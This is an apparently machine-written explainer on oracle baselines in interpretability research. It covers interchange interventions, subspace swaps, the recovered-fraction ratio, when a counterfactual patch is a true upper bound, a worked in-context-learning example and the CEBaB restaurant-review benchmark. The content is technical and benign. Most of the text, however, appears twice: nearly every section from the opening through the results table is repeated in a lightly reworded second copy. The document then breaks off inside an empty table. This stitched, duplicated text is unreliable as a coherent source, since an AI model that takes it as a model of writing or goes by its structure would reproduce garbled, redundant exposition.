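# Oracle baselines in interpretability: judging learned representations against a known counterfactual replacement

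## What an oracle baseline is and when it is a true upper bound

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal workings. Many of its methods lead researchers to claim that a particular part of the network's internal state carries certain information, such as the relation a question is about or the language an answer should be in. To test the claim, they edit that part while the network is running and measure how the output changes. The size of the change is hard to interpret by itself. If an edit raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, the method may have found nearly all the relevant information at that spot, or only a fraction of it.

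An oracle baseline gives a scale for judging the method under test. It is the effect of an oracle replacement, an edit that replaces a representation with a counterpart known to be correct, usually the state the same network computes when the input is actually changed. The edit is called an oracle because it uses information the method under test does not have. Papers also call the baseline a skyline, ceiling, reference or upper bound. "Upper bound" can mislead because it implies that no method can do better, which is true only under conditions many experiments do not meet.

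### Runs, sites and swaps

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has its own vector of activations, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the new vector after a simplified layer as the sum of the old vector, a contribution from attention and a contribution from a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between token positions, while the feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Information that is absent from a position at layer 10 can therefore arrive there from another position by layer 20. To specify a site, the place where they make an edit, researchers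 therefore need to give a layer, a token position and a component.

The test uses two runs of the model. The base run takes the original input, and the counterfactual run takes an input in which the property of interest has a different value and, ideally, everything else is the same. An interchange intervention repeats the base run but replaces some activation with its value from another run, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way, with a "base" input and one or more "source" inputs. Other papers call the two runs corrupted and clean, or target and donor, and call the operation activation patching, though Geiger and colleagues note that some writers also use that term for quite different edits.

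Let h be the activation vector at a site in the base run and h′ the vector at the same site in the counterfactual run. A full-state swap replaces h with h′. A subspace swap replaces only the part that lies in chosen directions:

h + P(h′ − h)

Here h′ − h is the difference between the two runs at that site, and P is a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in the chosen directions and deletes the rest. If P keeps everything, the formula gives the full-state swap. Replacing P with I − P, where I is the identity matrix, swaps the complement, which is everything except the chosen directions.

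For example, let h = (3, 1) and h′ = (5, 4), so the difference is (2, 3). Swapping along the first axis gives (5, 1). Swapping along the diagonal direction instead adds 2.5 to both coordinates and gives (5.5, 3.5). Although h and h′ both came from real runs, neither run produced the new first coordinate of 5.5, since it was 3 in one and 5 in the other.

The directions can come from a supervised search, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace whose swap best produces the output expected under a counterfactual. They can also come from training without labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a coefficient for each feature, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results.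 Training rewards a faithful reconstruction and penalises large or numerous coefficients. To make an edit, a researcher changes one or more coefficients and decodes again. This training does not guarantee that a dictionary entry matches a variable the model uses. Zhao points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats the entries as candidate estimates. The researcher also picks the dictionary's size without knowing how many features there are. An SAE therefore needs an outside check, which an oracle baseline can provide.

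### Measuring an effect

Three measures of the output are common. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top answer is correct. A log-probability margin is the log-probability of one answer minus that of a rival, so it can change even when the top answer doesn't. Agreement is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate agreement with a network that sees four shapes, arranged as two pairs, and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis is that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For a base input of two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, the right answer is "false", since only the first pair matches. The answer is also "false" for a source input of a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles,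 since only the second pair matches. The intervention replaces only the base run's result for the second pair with the one from the source run. Under the hypothesis, the network should then have "match" for both pairs and answer "true", an output that neither run gave. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the hypothesised algorithm agree.

The example also shows that a source run can differ from a counterfactual run. The counterfactual input for "the second pair matches" is two pentagons followed by two triangles. Swapping in the full state from the source input above would also carry over the result for the first pair and produce "false", the wrong output for this test. Although the activation would be genuine, the replacement would not be an oracle because it changes more than the property in question.

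The choice of measure affects the conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared measures on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio used to gauge how strongly the last token of the subject stood out was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by a margin, for the same edits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and trusting the margin most where they disagree. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers a margin to a count of flipped predictions, with good reason, because a count misses any shift too small to change the top answer. But a margin has no natural maximum, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the oracle as an upper bound.

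With a measure in hand, the comparison is a ratio:

recovered fraction = (method − unedited) / (oracle − unedited)

All three quantities are values of the same measure, and "unedited" is its value in the base run. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this ratio to the margin between the words "safer" and "riskier", with the unpatched donor run as the reference. A value of 0 means the edit left the score unchanged, 1 means it reproduced the donor's score, and a negative value means it moved the score away from the donor's. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) multiplies the same ratio by 100, calls it percent recovery, and uses it for several measures. The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for its own version.

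Zhao requires the ratio's denominator, the gap between the two reference values, to be positive and not too small. When the oracle hardly changes the output, even a trivial edit can score 300% recovery. Averaging the ratios across pairs makes this worse because it gives too much weight to pairs with tiny gaps. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator doesn't give those pairs extra weight.

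### Three sources of the right answer

Researchers get their known-correct counterpart from three places, and each settles a different question.

The most direct oracle baseline is the model's behaviour on an input that has actually been edited. If an explanation implies that a model would have answered differently had the prompt lacked some detail, one can delete the detail and run the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores explanations this way and acknowledges that anyone able to query the model could get the answer by running the counterfactual. The reference is exact because it is the model's actual behaviour on the edited input. The difficulty is in changing only the intended detail. CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that Geiger and colleagues use as an illustration, concerns the effect of food, service, noise and ambiance on a predicted star rating, so a rewritten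 review that changes the food must leave the other three alone. When a model predicts a simulated world, the simulator can make the edit exactly, as it does for the two moving discs in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026). However, editing the input does not show where in the network the information sits.

To find out where a model represents a property, researchers take an activation from the counterfactual run and insert it at a chosen site in the original run. This is the usual oracle for internal edits. The inserted value is right in a strong sense, because it is what the network itself computes at that site when the property really is different. However, it also includes every other difference between the two inputs that has reached the site, and its effect depends heavily on which site is chosen.

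A third option is to build the representation from known labels. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) does this for a task about sentences that mention two people by name. Its dictionary has one feature for each value of a labelled attribute, such as which name is the indirect object. As few as three active features approximate an activation well, and replacing one of them edits one attribute. The paper uses this dictionary as an "ideal" reference for SAEs, which have to find their features without the labels. The reference shows what is achievable with good information, but researchers might construct a better dictionary, so it is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

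The "activation oracles" in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Despite the similar name, they are an interpretability method of the kind that oracle baselines are used to judge, not oracle baselines themselves.

### When no method can do better

Replacing activations with their values from a counterfactual run gives an exact upper bound when the replaced activations cut every path from the network's input to its output. Let M be such a set of activations. The output then depends only on M, so we can write it as y = g(M). If we run the network on x but replace M(x) with M(x′), the values from the counterfactual run on x′, it computes g(M(x′)), which is also the output of the counterfactual run. The two outputs are identical, down to the last decimal if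 the arithmetic is deterministic. Agreement with the counterfactual run is therefore 100% and any distance from it is zero, so no other method can score higher.

Geiger and colleagues express the same condition in terms of causal mediation. The total effect of changing the input is the difference in output between the two runs. The indirect effect through a hidden vector is the change in output when the input stays the same and only that vector is set to its counterfactual value. If the two effects are equal, the vector is a complete mediator. They show that this is equivalent to a simplified causal diagram of the network in which the only path from input to output goes through that vector.

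In a transformer, the residual stream at one layer is a complete cut if the two prompts have equal length and researchers replace it at all token positions together. The vector at the last position after the last layer is also a complete cut if the only output of interest is the next token. A single position in the middle of the network is not a complete cut, because attention in later layers also reads from other positions, which still hold their base values. An individual attention head is even further from being a complete cut.

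Even replacing a complete cut gives an upper bound on only some measures, because it reproduces the counterfactual run, including its mistakes. Suppose the model answers 66% of the counterfactual prompts correctly. The oracle then also has 66% accuracy, but an edit that happened to push the model towards correct answers could reach 80%. That edit would agree with the counterfactual run less often than the oracle does, because it gets right some of what the run got wrong. An edit can also beat the oracle when the measure is agreement with a hypothesised algorithm, because the algorithm gives the right answer on inputs where the network fails.

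A margin is an even looser measure, because an edit can overshoot the counterfactual run. If that run favours the new answer by 3 units, an edit twice as strong may favour it by 5. From a starting point of 0, the stronger edit's recovered fraction is 167%, even though it resembles the counterfactual run less. Agreement with the run, by contrast, can never exceed 100%. One fix is to measure distance from the counterfactual margin, which penalises overshooting and undershooting equally.

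### When the bound fails

Most published oracle replacements are not complete cuts. A toy network with two internal variables shows what goes wrong. Its output is

y = x₁ + x₂

In the base run, both variables are 0 and so is the output. In the counterfactual run, both are 1 and the output is 2. Replacing only x₁ with its counterfactual value gives 1 + 0 = 1. This is a valid oracle for that site, and it restores half of the difference between the two outputs. If a method instead sets x₁ to 2, the output is 2 + 0 = 2, which matches the counterfactual run. The method has then recovered 200% of the single-site oracle's effect and 100% of the difference between the runs.

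The second figure is more dangerous because it looks like a perfect score. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that x₁ carries all of the information, when it carries half and the edit supplied the rest by pushing x₁ to a value it took in neither run. Testing more pairs of inputs can reveal the error if x₁ and x₂ do not always change together. For a counterfactual with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the correct output is 1, but a rule that doubles x₁ gives 2.

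Oracle replacements, like learned edits, can produce unnatural states. After the honest swap, the toy network holds x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a combination that occurred in neither run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that such mixtures are hard to avoid. In its simplest setting, the natural states of one class fill a ball, and an edit takes one coordinate from one natural state and the rest from another. For example, (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both lie inside a disc of radius 1, but taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre. The proof shows that with enough swaps, some results are certain to land outside. A partial oracle may therefore fall short because some of the information took another route or because the later layers responded badly to an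 unnatural state, and the score does not distinguish between these reasons.

A method can beat a partial oracle by compensating for what the oracle left in place, as in the toy case, or by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Neither is evidence that the method found more of the information than the oracle contained.

### A worked case: subspaces for in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →", a model continues with Nairobi without being told that the task is to name capitals. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small set of directions carries the inferred task. The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with 34 relations of this kind and twelve examples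 per prompt. It examined the 4,096-dimensional residual stream vector at layer 30, at the token from which the model has to answer.

They chose the site by running full-state swaps at every layer. The swap had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14, but the effect appeared around layers 15 to 20 and rose steeply after layer 21. The donor activation was genuine at every depth, so the early failures don't show that it was wrong. The information from the examples had not yet reached that token, and later attention layers copied it from positions that still held the base run's values. A recovered fraction computed at layer 10 would have had a denominator close to zero.

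Tang and colleagues found the directions by measuring how activations at the site vary together with the correct answers. They kept the smallest set of directions accounting for 98% of this shared variation, which was 73. They then applied the subspace swap with the formula above. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and on a translation task in which Llama-3-8B had to infer from examples whether to answer in French or Spanish. The figures are accuracies, except in the last two rows.

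| | Llama-3-8B, facts | Qwen2.5-7B, facts | Llama-3-8B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited base run | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Counterfactual run | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Full-state swap | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Subspace swap | 60.5% (73 of 4,096 dimensions) | 53.0% (45 of 3,584) | 29.6% (92 of 4,096) |
| Complement swap | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Recovered fraction, against the counterfactual run | 78.8% | 83.7% | 40.5% |
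| Recovered fraction, against the full-state swap | 80.4% | 83.7% | about 56% |

In the main experiment, the subspace swap gains 20.5 points over the unedited run. The counterfactual run, with the twelve examples in place, gains 26 points. Dividing 20.5 by 26 gives 78.8%, the figure Tang and colleagues report, which is the share of the examples' whole effect that passes through these 73 directions at this site. The full-state swap gains 25.5 points, and dividing by that instead gives 80.4%, the share of what any faithful transfer at this site could bring over. This is the fairer standard for a method confined to the site. The choice hardly matters here because layer 30 is close to the top of a 32-layer model, so little can bypass the site.

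The choice of baseline matters a good deal on the translation task. The full-state swap reaches only 52.6%, against 73.0% for the real French prompt, so the subspace swap scores 40.5% relative to the real prompt and about 56% relative to the full-state swap. By the complete-cut argument, whatever the full-state swap fails to restore must come from the remaining attention to other positions, where the Spanish examples are still in place. But in a companion experiment that also overrides the language of the context, the full-state swap redirected 72.0% of outputs and the subspace swap about 66%, which is over 90% of the full-state result. Tang and colleagues attribute the subspace's shortfall in the first experiment to lexical, calibration or decoding factors outside it. That cannot explain why the full-state swap, which carries over everything at the site, also did so much better in the companion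 experiment, so I would treat the 56% with caution.

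## What an oracle baseline is and when it is a true upper bound

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal workings. Many of its methods lead to a claim that a certain part of the network's internal state carries certain information, such as the relation a question is about or the language an answer should be in. To test the claim, researchers edit that part while the network is running and measure how the output changes. The size of the change is hard to interpret by itself. If an edit raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, the method may have found nearly all the relevant information at that spot or only a fraction of it.

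An oracle baseline supplies the missing scale by measuring the effect of an oracle replacement. This is an edit that swaps a representation for a counterpart known to be correct, usually the state the same network computes when the input itself is changed. It is called an oracle because the edit uses information that the method under test does not have. Papers also call the baseline a skyline, ceiling, reference or upper bound. The name "upper bound" can mislead because it implies that no method can do better, which is true only under conditions that many experiments do not meet.

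### Runs, sites and swaps

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate results are called activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has its own vector of activations, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) writes a simplified layer's output as the sum of the old vector, a contribution from attention and a contribution from a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on one token position at a time, but attention moves information between positions, so information missing from a position at layer 10 can still arrive there at layer 20. Researchers must therefore specify a layer, a token position and a component to identify a site, the place where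 they make an edit.

The test uses two runs of the model. The base run uses the original input, and the counterfactual run uses an input in which the property of interest has a different value and, ideally, everything else is the same. An interchange intervention repeats the base run but overwrites some activation with its value from another run, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines it this way, with a "base" input and one or more "source" inputs. Other papers call the two runs corrupted and clean, or target and donor, and call the operation activation patching, though *Causal Abstraction* notes that some writers also use that term for quite different edits.

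Let h be the activation vector at a site in the base run and h′ the vector at the same site in the counterfactual run. A full-state swap replaces h with h′. A subspace swap replaces only the part that lies in chosen directions:

h + P(h′ − h)

Here h′ − h is the difference between the two runs at that site, and P is a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector in the chosen directions and deletes the rest. If P keeps everything, the formula gives the full-state swap. Replacing P with I − P, where I is the identity matrix, swaps only the complement, which is everything outside the chosen directions.

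For example, let h = (3, 1) and h′ = (5, 4), so the difference is (2, 3). Swapping along the first axis gives (5, 1). Swapping along the diagonal direction adds 2.5 to both coordinates and gives (5.5, 3.5). The first coordinate was 3 in one run and 5 in the other, so combining components from two real runs can produce a value that occurred in neither.

The directions can come from a supervised search, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace whose swap best produces the output expected under a counterfactual. They can also come from training without labels, as in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector into a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a dictionary direction and adds up the results. Training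 rewards faithful reconstruction and penalises large or numerous coefficients. To make an edit, a researcher changes one or more coefficients and decodes again. This training does not guarantee that a dictionary entry matches a variable the model uses. Zhao points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats the entries as candidate estimates. The researcher also has to pick the dictionary's size without knowing how many features there are. An SAE therefore needs an external check, which an oracle baseline can provide.

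### Measuring an effect

Three measures of the output are common. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top answer is correct. A log-probability margin is the log-probability of one answer minus that of another, so it can change even when the top answer doesn't. Agreement is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate agreement with a network that takes four shapes, arranged as two pairs, and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis is that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In one case, the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, and the correct output is "false" because only the first pair matches. The source input is a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles, so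 the correct output is also "false". The intervention copies only the result for the second pair from the source run into the base run. Under the hypothesis, the network should then have "match" for both pairs and output "true", which neither original run did. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the hypothesised algorithm agree.

The example also shows that a source run and a counterfactual run can differ. The counterfactual for "the second pair matches" is two pentagons followed by two triangles. A full-state swap from the source input given above would also carry over the result for the first pair and produce "false", the wrong output for this test. Although the activation would come from a real run, the replacement would not be an oracle, because it changes more than the property in question.

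The choice of measure affects the conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared measures on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio used to gauge how strongly the subject's last token stood out was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by a margin, even though the edits were the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and trusting the margin most where they disagree. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers a margin to a count of flipped predictions, which makes sense because a count misses any shift too small to change the top answer. But a margin has no natural maximum, which is a problem when the oracle is treated as an upper bound.

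With a measure in hand, the comparison is a ratio:

recovered fraction = (method − unedited) / (oracle − unedited)

All three quantities are values of the same measure, and "unedited" is its value in the base run. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this ratio for the margin between the words "safer" and "riskier", with the unpatched donor run as the reference. A value of 0 means the edit left the score unchanged, 1 means it reproduced the donor's score, and a negative value means it moved the score away from the donor's. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) multiplies the same ratio by 100, calls it percent recovery, and uses it for several measures. The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for its own version.

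Zhao requires the ratio's denominator, the gap between the two reference values, to be positive and not too small. When the oracle hardly changes the output, a trivial edit can appear to recover 300% of the gap. Averaging the ratios across pairs can make this worse, because pairs with tiny gaps get outsized weight. Dividing the average numerator by the average gap avoids that weighting.

### Three sources of the right answer

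Researchers get their known-correct counterpart from three places, and each settles a different question.

The most direct reference is the model's output on an input that has actually been edited. If an explanation implies that a model would have answered differently had the prompt lacked some detail, one can test this by deleting the detail and rerunning the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores explanations this way and concedes that anyone able to query the model could get the answer by running the counterfactual. This reference is exact because it is the behaviour the explanation is meant to predict. The hard part is changing only the intended detail. CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that Geiger and colleagues use as an illustration, concerns the effect of food, service, noise and ambiance on a predicted star rating, so a rewritten review that changes the food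 must leave the other three alone. When a model predicts a simulated world, the simulator can supply the exact reference, as it does for the two moving discs in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026). However, editing the input does not show where in the network the information is located.

The usual oracle for internal edits is an activation that researchers take from the counterfactual run and insert at a chosen site in the original run. It is correct in a strong sense, because it is the value the model itself computes at that site when the property is different. But it also includes every other difference between the two inputs that has reached the site, and its effect depends heavily on which site researchers choose.

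A third option is to build the representation from known labels. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) does this for a task about sentences that name two people. Its dictionary has one feature for each value of a labelled attribute, such as which name is the indirect object. As few as three active features approximate an activation well, and replacing one of them edits one attribute. The dictionary serves as an "ideal" reference for SAEs, which have to find their features without the labels. It shows what is achievable with good information, but it is not a guaranteed upper bound, because a better construction might outperform it.

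*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Despite the similar name, these "activation oracles" are an interpretability method, the kind of method that an oracle baseline is used to judge.

### When no method can do better

Replacing activations with their values from a counterfactual run gives an exact upper bound when the replaced activations, M, cut every path from the network's input to its output. The output then depends only on M, so it can be written as y = g(M). If the base run on input x has M(x) replaced with M(x′), the values from the counterfactual run on x′, the network outputs g(M(x′)), the same output as in the counterfactual run. The two outputs are numerically identical if the arithmetic is deterministic. Agreement with the counterfactual run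 is 100% and any distance from it is zero, so another method can at best tie.

Geiger and colleagues state the same condition in terms of causal mediation. The total effect of changing the input is the resulting difference in output. The indirect effect through a hidden vector is the difference in output when the input stays the same and only the hidden vector is set to its counterfactual value. If the two effects are equal, the vector is a complete mediator. They show that complete mediation is equivalent to a simplified causal graph of the network in which the input affects the output only through that vector.

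In a transformer, the residual stream at one layer is a complete cut if the two prompts have the same length and researchers replace the stream at every token position at once. If the only output of interest is the next token, the vector at the last position after the last layer is also a complete cut. A single position in the middle of the network is not a complete cut, because attention in later layers brings in information from other positions, which still hold their base values. An individual attention head is even further from being one.

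Even a complete cut gives an upper bound on only some measures, because it reproduces the counterfactual run, including its mistakes. If the model answers 66% of the counterfactual prompts correctly, the oracle also scores 66%, while an edit that happened to push the model towards correct answers could score 80%. That edit would exceed the supposed upper bound on accuracy, even though it would agree with the counterfactual run less often than the oracle does. The same can happen when the measure is agreement with a hypothesised algorithm, because the algorithm gives the right answer on inputs where the network fails.

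A margin is looser still, because an edit can overshoot it, whereas agreement with the counterfactual run can never exceed 100%. If the counterfactual run favours the new answer by 3 units, an edit twice as strong may favour it by 5. From a starting point of 0, that is a recovered fraction of 167%, even though the stronger edit resembles the counterfactual run less. One fix is to measure distance from the counterfactual margin, which penalises overshooting and undershooting equally.

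### When the bound fails

Most sites that researchers care about are not complete cuts. A toy network with two internal variables shows what goes wrong. Its output is

y = x₁ + x₂

In the base run, both variables are 0 and so is the output. In the counterfactual run, both are 1 and the output is 2. If a researcher replaces only x₁ with its counterfactual value, the output is 1 + 0 = 1. This is a valid oracle for that site, and it restores half of the difference between the two outputs. If a method instead sets x₁ to 2, the output is 2 + 0 = 2, which matches the counterfactual run. The method has then recovered 200% of the single-site oracle's effect and 100% of the difference between the base and counterfactual runs.

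The 100% figure is more misleading because it looks like a perfect score. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that x₁ carries all of the information, when it carries half and the edit supplied the rest by setting x₁ to a value it had in neither run. Testing more pairs of inputs can reveal the error if x₁ and x₂ do not always change together. For example, on a counterfactual with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the correct output is 1, but a rule that doubles x₁ gives 2.

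Oracle replacements, like learned edits, can produce unnatural states. After the honest swap, the toy network holds x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a combination that occurred in neither run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that such mixtures are hard to avoid. In its simplest setting, the natural states of one class fill a ball, and an edit replaces one coordinate of a natural state with the same coordinate from another. In a disc of radius 1, for example, (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both lie inside, but swapping one coordinate can give (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre. With enough swaps, some results are certain to land outside. A partial oracle may therefore fall short because some of the information took another route or because the later layers responded badly to a state unlike those they normally receive, and the score does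 not distinguish these two causes.

A method can beat a partial oracle by compensating for what the oracle left unchanged, as in the toy case, or by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. Neither is evidence that the method found more of the information than the oracle contained.

### A worked case: subspaces for in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →", a model continues with "Nairobi" without being told that the task is to name capitals. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small set of directions carries the inferred task. Their main experiment used Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with 34 relations of this kind and twelve examples per prompt. They worked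 with the 4,096-dimensional residual stream vector at layer 30, at the token from which the model has to answer.

They chose the site by running full-state swaps at every layer. In layers 0 to 14 the swap did almost nothing. It began to work around layers 15 to 20, and its effect rose steeply after layer 21. The donor activation was equally genuine at every layer, so the early failures don't show that it was wrong. The information from the examples had probably not yet reached that token, and later attention read it from positions that still held the base run's values. A recovered fraction computed at layer 10 would have had a denominator close to zero.

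To find the directions, Tang and colleagues measured how activations at the site vary together with the correct answers, and kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for 98% of that shared variation, which gave 73 dimensions. They then applied the subspace swap using the formula above. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and on a translation task in which Llama-3-8B had to infer from examples whether to answer in French or Spanish. The figures are accuracies, except in the last two rows.

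| | Llama-3-8B, facts | Qwen2.5-7B, facts | Llama-3-8B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited base run | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Counterfactual run | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Full-state swap | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Subspace swap | 60.5% (73 of 4,096 dimensions) | 53.0% (45 of 3,584) | 29.6% (92 of 4,096) |
| Complement swap | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Recovered fraction, against the counterfactual run | 78.8% | 83.7% | 40.5% |
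| Recovered fraction, against the full-state swap | 80.4% | 83.7% | about 56% |

In the main experiment, the subspace swap gains 20.5 points over the unedited run. The counterfactual run, with the twelve examples in place, gains 26 points, so the subspace swap recovers 78.8% (20.5/26) of the examples' whole effect, the figure Tang and colleagues report. The full-state swap gains 25.5 points, so the subspace swap recovers 80.4% (20.5/25.5) of what the model's own activation transfers at this site. The full-state swap is the fairer standard for a method confined to the site. The choice hardly matters here, because layer 30 is close to the top of a 32-layer model and little of the examples' effect can still bypass it.

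The choice of scale matters a good deal on the translation task. The full-state swap reaches only 52.6%, against 73.0% for the real French prompt, so the subspace swap scores 40.5% relative to the real prompt and about 56% relative to the full-state swap. By the complete-cut argument, the full-state swap must fall short because the model still attends to other positions, where the Spanish examples remain in place. But in a companion experiment that also overrides the language of the context, the full-state swap redirected 72.0% of outputs and the subspace swap about 66%, a ratio above 90%. Tang and colleagues attribute the subspace's lower accuracy to lexical, calibration or decoding factors outside it. That cannot explain why the full-state swap, which carries over everything at the site, also did so much better in the companion experiment, so the 56% calls for some caution.

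Another of their experiments happens to show that the counterfactual run's accuracy is not an upper bound on the edited run's accuracy. When they swapped full states between prompts for two different relations, 76.0% of the edited outputs followed the new relation, while the model's ordinary accuracy on that relation, when given examples, was 75.0%. The one-point difference is probably noise, but it still puts the edited run above the supposed maximum.

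A recovered fraction of 80% could mean that the task information is present in many copies, any of which would suffice, or that the edit works only because it is large. Swapping the other 4,023 dimensions (the complement swap) left accuracy unchanged, which is evidence against both explanations at this site. Random subspaces of the same size provide a further control. In an experiment on overriding one relation with another, edits to the learned subspace succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace and 2.5% with no edit.

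A complement can score zero and still contain useful information. Swapping it alone does not improve accuracy, but adding it when the 73 dimensions are already in place raises accuracy from 60.5% to 65.5%, so the effects of the two parts do not add up to the effect of the whole. On Qwen2.5-7B, the complement swap lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%, a recovered fraction of about −47%, which looks more like damage from a mismatched mixture than like missing information.

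In a variant of the test, Tang and colleagues split the change in activation that the examples cause into the two parts and added each part separately to a run without examples. With twelve examples, the complement alone reached 58%, against about 66% for the subspace and 75% for the intact model. The difference from the flat 40.0% of the main experiment may come from the base run, which they describe in one place as a prompt with no examples and in another as a corrupted prompt, such as one with shuffled labels. If the labels were shuffled, the complement swap left misleading task information in the 73 dimensions, which could have masked whatever the complement carried. They claim only that the subspace is the dominant carrier of the task.

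## Explanations judged against real edits to the input

When the oracle is the model's output on an edited input, researchers do not need to patch anything inside the network, so they avoid the problem of partial cuts. To measure how much a restaurant review's predicted rating depends on the food, they can rewrite the review so that the food is bad, run the model again and see how far the rating falls.

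### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) made such edits on a large scale. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants towards stated goals, such as making the service bad or removing any opinion of it, and tried to keep everything else the same. This gave 15,089 texts in all. Five workers labelled the food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five gave it an overall star rating. The majority label matched the goal in 99% of the edits. In a toy example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets 4 stars, and the same review with terrible lobster gets 2.

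The oracle here is the model's response to the edit, not the workers' star ratings. An explanation of the model has to match that response even where people would respond differently. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to predict the star ratings. When edits changed the description of the food from negative to positive, BERT's prediction rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84 in the human ratings. For service, BERT's prediction rose by 1.42 stars and the human ratings by 0.98. BERT apparently overreacts to service, but a correct explanation of BERT should still give 1.42.

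For a single pair of texts, the true effect of the edit is

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

where N gives the model's probabilities for the five star ratings. An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing the edited review. Its error is the distance between the predicted and measured effects, averaged over all pairs, so the oracle has an error of 0.

Abraham and colleagues used three distances to compare the predicted effect of an edit with its actual effect. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, a second distance compares only their sizes, and L2 (ordinary Euclidean) distance depends on both. For example, suppose an edit changes a model's probabilities for three ratings from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The actual effect is the difference, (0.5, 0.1, −0.6). A method that predicts half of this, (0.25, 0.05, −0.3), has a cosine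 distance of 0 because the direction is right, but a distance of about 0.39 on each of the other two measures.

### Why a borrowed review did so well

Abraham and colleagues used a baseline they call an approximate counterfactual. To predict how the model's output would change if the food in a review turned bad, they picked another diner's review with bad food and the same labels for the other three aspects, ran the model on it, and subtracted the model's output for the original. The second review is a real input, but it also differs from the original in cuisine, length and style, so running the model on it gives a source run, not a true counterfactual run.

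The table gives the errors for BERT on the five-star task. Lower is better.

| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction (cosine) | Size | Both (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
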